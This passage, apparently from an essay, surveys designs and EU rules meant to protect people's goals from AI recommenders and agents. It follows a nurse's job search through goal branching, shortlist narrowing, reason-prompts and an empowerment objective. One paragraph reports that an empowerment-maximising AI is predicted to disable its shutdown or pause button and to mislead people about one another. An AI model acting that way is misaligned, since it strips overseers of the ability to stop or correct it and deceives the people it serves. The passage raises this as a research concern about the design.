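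The nurse will also say things in conversation that conflict with her saved answers. If the assistant ignores them, she can't revise her goal, but if it adopts them all, a passing mood can redirect the search. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a software pattern called "branch and compare goals", which separates exploring a goal from adopting it:

1. The system keeps pursuing the goal that the person has authorised.
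2. It creates separate branches with different goals or priorities.
3. It predicts what pursuing each of them would lead to.
4. The person compares the results and keeps her goal, revises it or rejects every alternative. She records her reasons for any change.
5. The system adopts a new goal only after someone with the authority to do so approves it, and after checking it against any constraints.

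In one of two hypothetical cases, a community is choosing among local energy projects. Residents start out favouring energy output, and a branch shows them what would happen if they gave more weight to preserving land. The forecasting model stays the same, so any difference between the branches comes from the priorities. To check whether residents understood the choice, organisers would ask them to explain an unfamiliar trade-off and fairly describe a reason for the opposing view.

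Branches would also let the nurse test whether her goals control the results. She could ask for jobs that give her time with her children, then jobs that pay well, then jobs that offer adventure. If all three branches led to night work with the staffing agency's clients, she would see that her goal made no difference, which a single list can't show her.

Zhu and colleagues present the pattern as untested. They wrote the two cases and judged the results themselves. They expect it to take time and delay changes, and they warn that the choice of branches can steer people too. They think just asking the person is simpler when goals are clear and stable. Some of the software for the pattern already exists. LangGraph, a tool for building AI agents, lets developers resume a saved agent along a different path. Doing so can repeat actions in the outside world, so a careless simulation could send a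 real resignation letter.

The approval step is also weaker for one person than for a community, because the nurse would be approving a change that the comparison may have caused.

### Letting the machine narrow and the person choose

A shortlist can help people who can't tell when to trust a machine. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system in which they don't have to. An AI agent scores every available action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst 0. The person may then choose any action whose score is at least

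1 − ε

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves her the first two. At 1 she can choose anything, and at 0 she gets little more than the AI's favourite. The system also adds a small random boost to every score except the best, which makes it easier to find a good ε by experiment.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest has 100 tiles, and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. With ε near 0.1, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The reward roughly counts the tiles lost, so compared with people playing alone, these players seem to have lost about 30% fewer tiles and the AI alone about 28% fewer. The human choice therefore added less than two percentage points. This gain may be a little too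 high, because the researchers compared many values of ε and reported the best.

The result is still impressive because people did better than a much stronger AI player without having to know when it was wrong. But the experimenters had set the goal, which the AI and the players shared. If a player had cared most about saving one old oak in the corner, the system might have removed every move that would save it, and she couldn't have overruled the system.

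Finding the best ε also requires a measure of success. The game has one, but the nurse's career doesn't, at least not for years. A company could also tune ε to increase its commission. The design therefore suits people who have already settled on a goal that the score measures. A button that brings back the removed actions would protect everyone else, although people who used it badly would lose some of the design's benefit.

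### Making people stop before they accept

Even with a good shortlist, people may accept the first item without thinking. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a simple obstacle to this with university students who had written short research proposals. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately bad, such as one that relied on invented references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

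Writing a reason cut students' acceptance of bad suggestions from 65% to 41%. Their acceptance of good suggestions didn't fall (81% without reasons and 86% with them), so they became more selective, though many of their reasons were superficial.

Other prompts have worked less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some containing deliberate errors. One prompt was about the assumptions behind a plan, and another was about what would happen if a step changed. People accepted faulty work less often with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, but neither differed significantly from having no prompt. Overall accuracy was lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks.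 Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, so what people find useful is again a poor guide to what works.

The amount of friction also matters. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. For example, someone who has to type a reason for every choice of restaurant may soon enter anything just to continue.

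These prompts target mistakes that an expert could identify. To protect the nurse's goal, a prompt would have to ask about her priorities, such as "This ranking values an extra weekly hour with your children at £1,000 a year. Is that right?" She could answer in seconds, and her answer might change which job ranks first. A night's delay would also protect her, but only against influences that fade by morning.

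### Keeping many goals within reach

A system trained to satisfy the nurse has an incentive to make her easier to satisfy. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to remove that incentive by having the AI increase people's power to reach many different goals. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal a person has. For each goal g that she might have, it estimates C(g), roughly the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a reduction for delay. Her power, in bits, is

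I = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all these goals

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If the nurse were certain to get any of ten jobs she might want, her power would be log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If she had only an even chance of getting whichever one she tried for, the sum would be 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 and her power would be 1.3 bits. Three jobs she was certain to get would give her more power, at 1.6 bits. The sum includes goals she doesn't currently have, so the AI gains nothing just by talking her into wanting a job in software.

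When the AI combines several people's power, it gives extra weight to those with the least. In a simple version, it tries to minimise the sum of 1/X, where X is each person's effective number of options. Two people with two options each give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI left one person with only one option, her 1/X would be 1, so the total would exceed 1 however many options the other person gained.

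The formula also gives reasons to keep menus short. In the model, people make more mistakes with longer menus, and the best length is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably a person picks what suits her goal. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the AI would offer 19 options. She would then pick the one that fits her goal only 53% of the time, compared with 69% if it offered ten. The longer menu wins because the formula also rewards the number of goals within reach, but many people would prefer to make fewer mistakes.

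Another consequence is that the AI sometimes checks before it obeys. In an example where people give the wrong order 10% of the time and don't mind a short wait, the AI does best by asking for confirmation once. A confirmation request would help the nurse whose agent was about to resign from her job on her behalf.

The idea has had only a small test so far. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) simulated a robot and a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go.

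The theory also predicts behaviour that people may not want. The AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, because once destroyed it could never help anyone again, and it might disable a pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that maximised one person's power reduced a bystander's in 106 of 110 simulated layouts. Making the assistant count both people's power helped the bystander in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Some conflicts would remain, because an assistant cannot keep a ward's only day-shift post open for two nurses who both want it.

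Somebody also has to decide which goals to count. If the designers count 500 nearly identical sales jobs as separate goals, the nurse has nine bits of power even though none of those jobs offers a real choice. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient set of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a related measure of power to an assistant that helps programmers write code. They trained it to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. A career assistant could similarly fill in salaries and travel times, then leave the user to weigh them. But predictable decisions can still be important. If most nurses who ask about new careers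 want better pay, the assistant might assume that a particular nurse does too and never ask.

### What European law requires

These designs are voluntary, but European Union law imposes four related duties, two from the AI Act and two from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines.

| Rule | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulation | Anyone who sells or uses AI for it |
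| AI Act, Article 14 | Requires that people can oversee the system | Providers of high-risk AI |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria and any options for changing them | Online platforms, except most small firms |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Requires a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

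Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission has published non-binding guidelines, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

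Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The list includes filtering job applications, so the rules would cover the hiring manager with 250 applicants. They probably don't cover a chatbot that suggests careers to the nurse, but they might cover the staffing agency's assistant, because targeted job advertising is also on the list.

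None of the four rules reliably covers a shortlist that is accurate but narrow. In the shortlist model, the selector describes C, D and E truthfully but leaves out A and B. A regulator might argue that a deliberate omission is deceptive, but would also have to show significant harm, and a job worth 6 to the nurse instead of 10 may not qualify. If A and B are missing only because the model is biased towards early options, there may be no manipulative technique to ban. Article 14 wouldn't help either, because the nurse can reject C without ever learning about A.

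Under Article 27, the nurse could learn how a platform ranks jobs, but not which jobs she missed. A version without profiling could help if her profile caused the omission, as when language models gave women more cautious negotiating agendas than they gave men. But that version would not use the platform's information about her children and working hours. It is unclear how far these two articles apply to a chatbot's private answers, since the Act's main categories are search engines and services that spread information to the public.

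A law could require auditors to submit the same person's details with different goals and publish how much the results differed. That would apply the control test to the whole process without relying on the nurse to notice what is missing.

### When others don't wait

Most of these protections take time, so people who use them may lose opportunities to those who act faster. Suppose the nurse can apply now for a job worth 10 to her, or compare it with others first and end up with one worth 12. Each day she waits, there is a 10% chance that faster applicants take all the good jobs. Waiting one day is worthwhile, because 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, but waiting two isn't, because 0.81 × 12 ≈ 9.7. If more applicants let AI agents apply for them and the daily risk rises to 20%, even one day is too long. Applicants might all prefer a slower market, but none of them can create one by slowing down alone.

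Organisations face the same pressure, and machines that plan hundreds of times faster than staff will probably increase it. Its strength is uncertain because none of the experiments on these designs had people compete against rivals who skipped the extra step. However, a company that saves time by accepting AI suggestions without checking them has to deal with the resulting mistakes.

People can avoid much of the delay by thinking about their goals before they have to compete on speed. Job adverts open and close within days, but the nurse's priorities will probably last longer. She could spend two evenings deciding how much an hour with her children is worth, then let her assistant apply within a minute of a suitable job appearing. Military commanders already do something similar when they state their intent before their staff make plans. This works less well for someone who discovers what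 she wants by comparing options.

Zhu and colleagues suggest letting people learn alongside the machine. The system finishes urgent work while people study its results at their own pace, and it waits for them only before a decision that requires their understanding. Zhu and colleagues warn that urgent work can postpone the learning indefinitely, so someone has to be responsible for making sure it happens.

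A common rule can help when everyone is rushing because everyone else is. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. If employers similarly had to keep job offers open for a week, the nurse could take a few days to decide without losing the offer to someone who accepted at once.

Faster deliberation wouldn't protect goals that are expensive to pursue. Suppose one hospital wants to treat patients with complicated illnesses, while its rival lets an AI system find the most profitable operations. The first hospital may shrink even if it makes every decision instantly, because its goal costs more. To keep that goal, it would need funding that pays for those patients, or rules that require its rival to treat them too.
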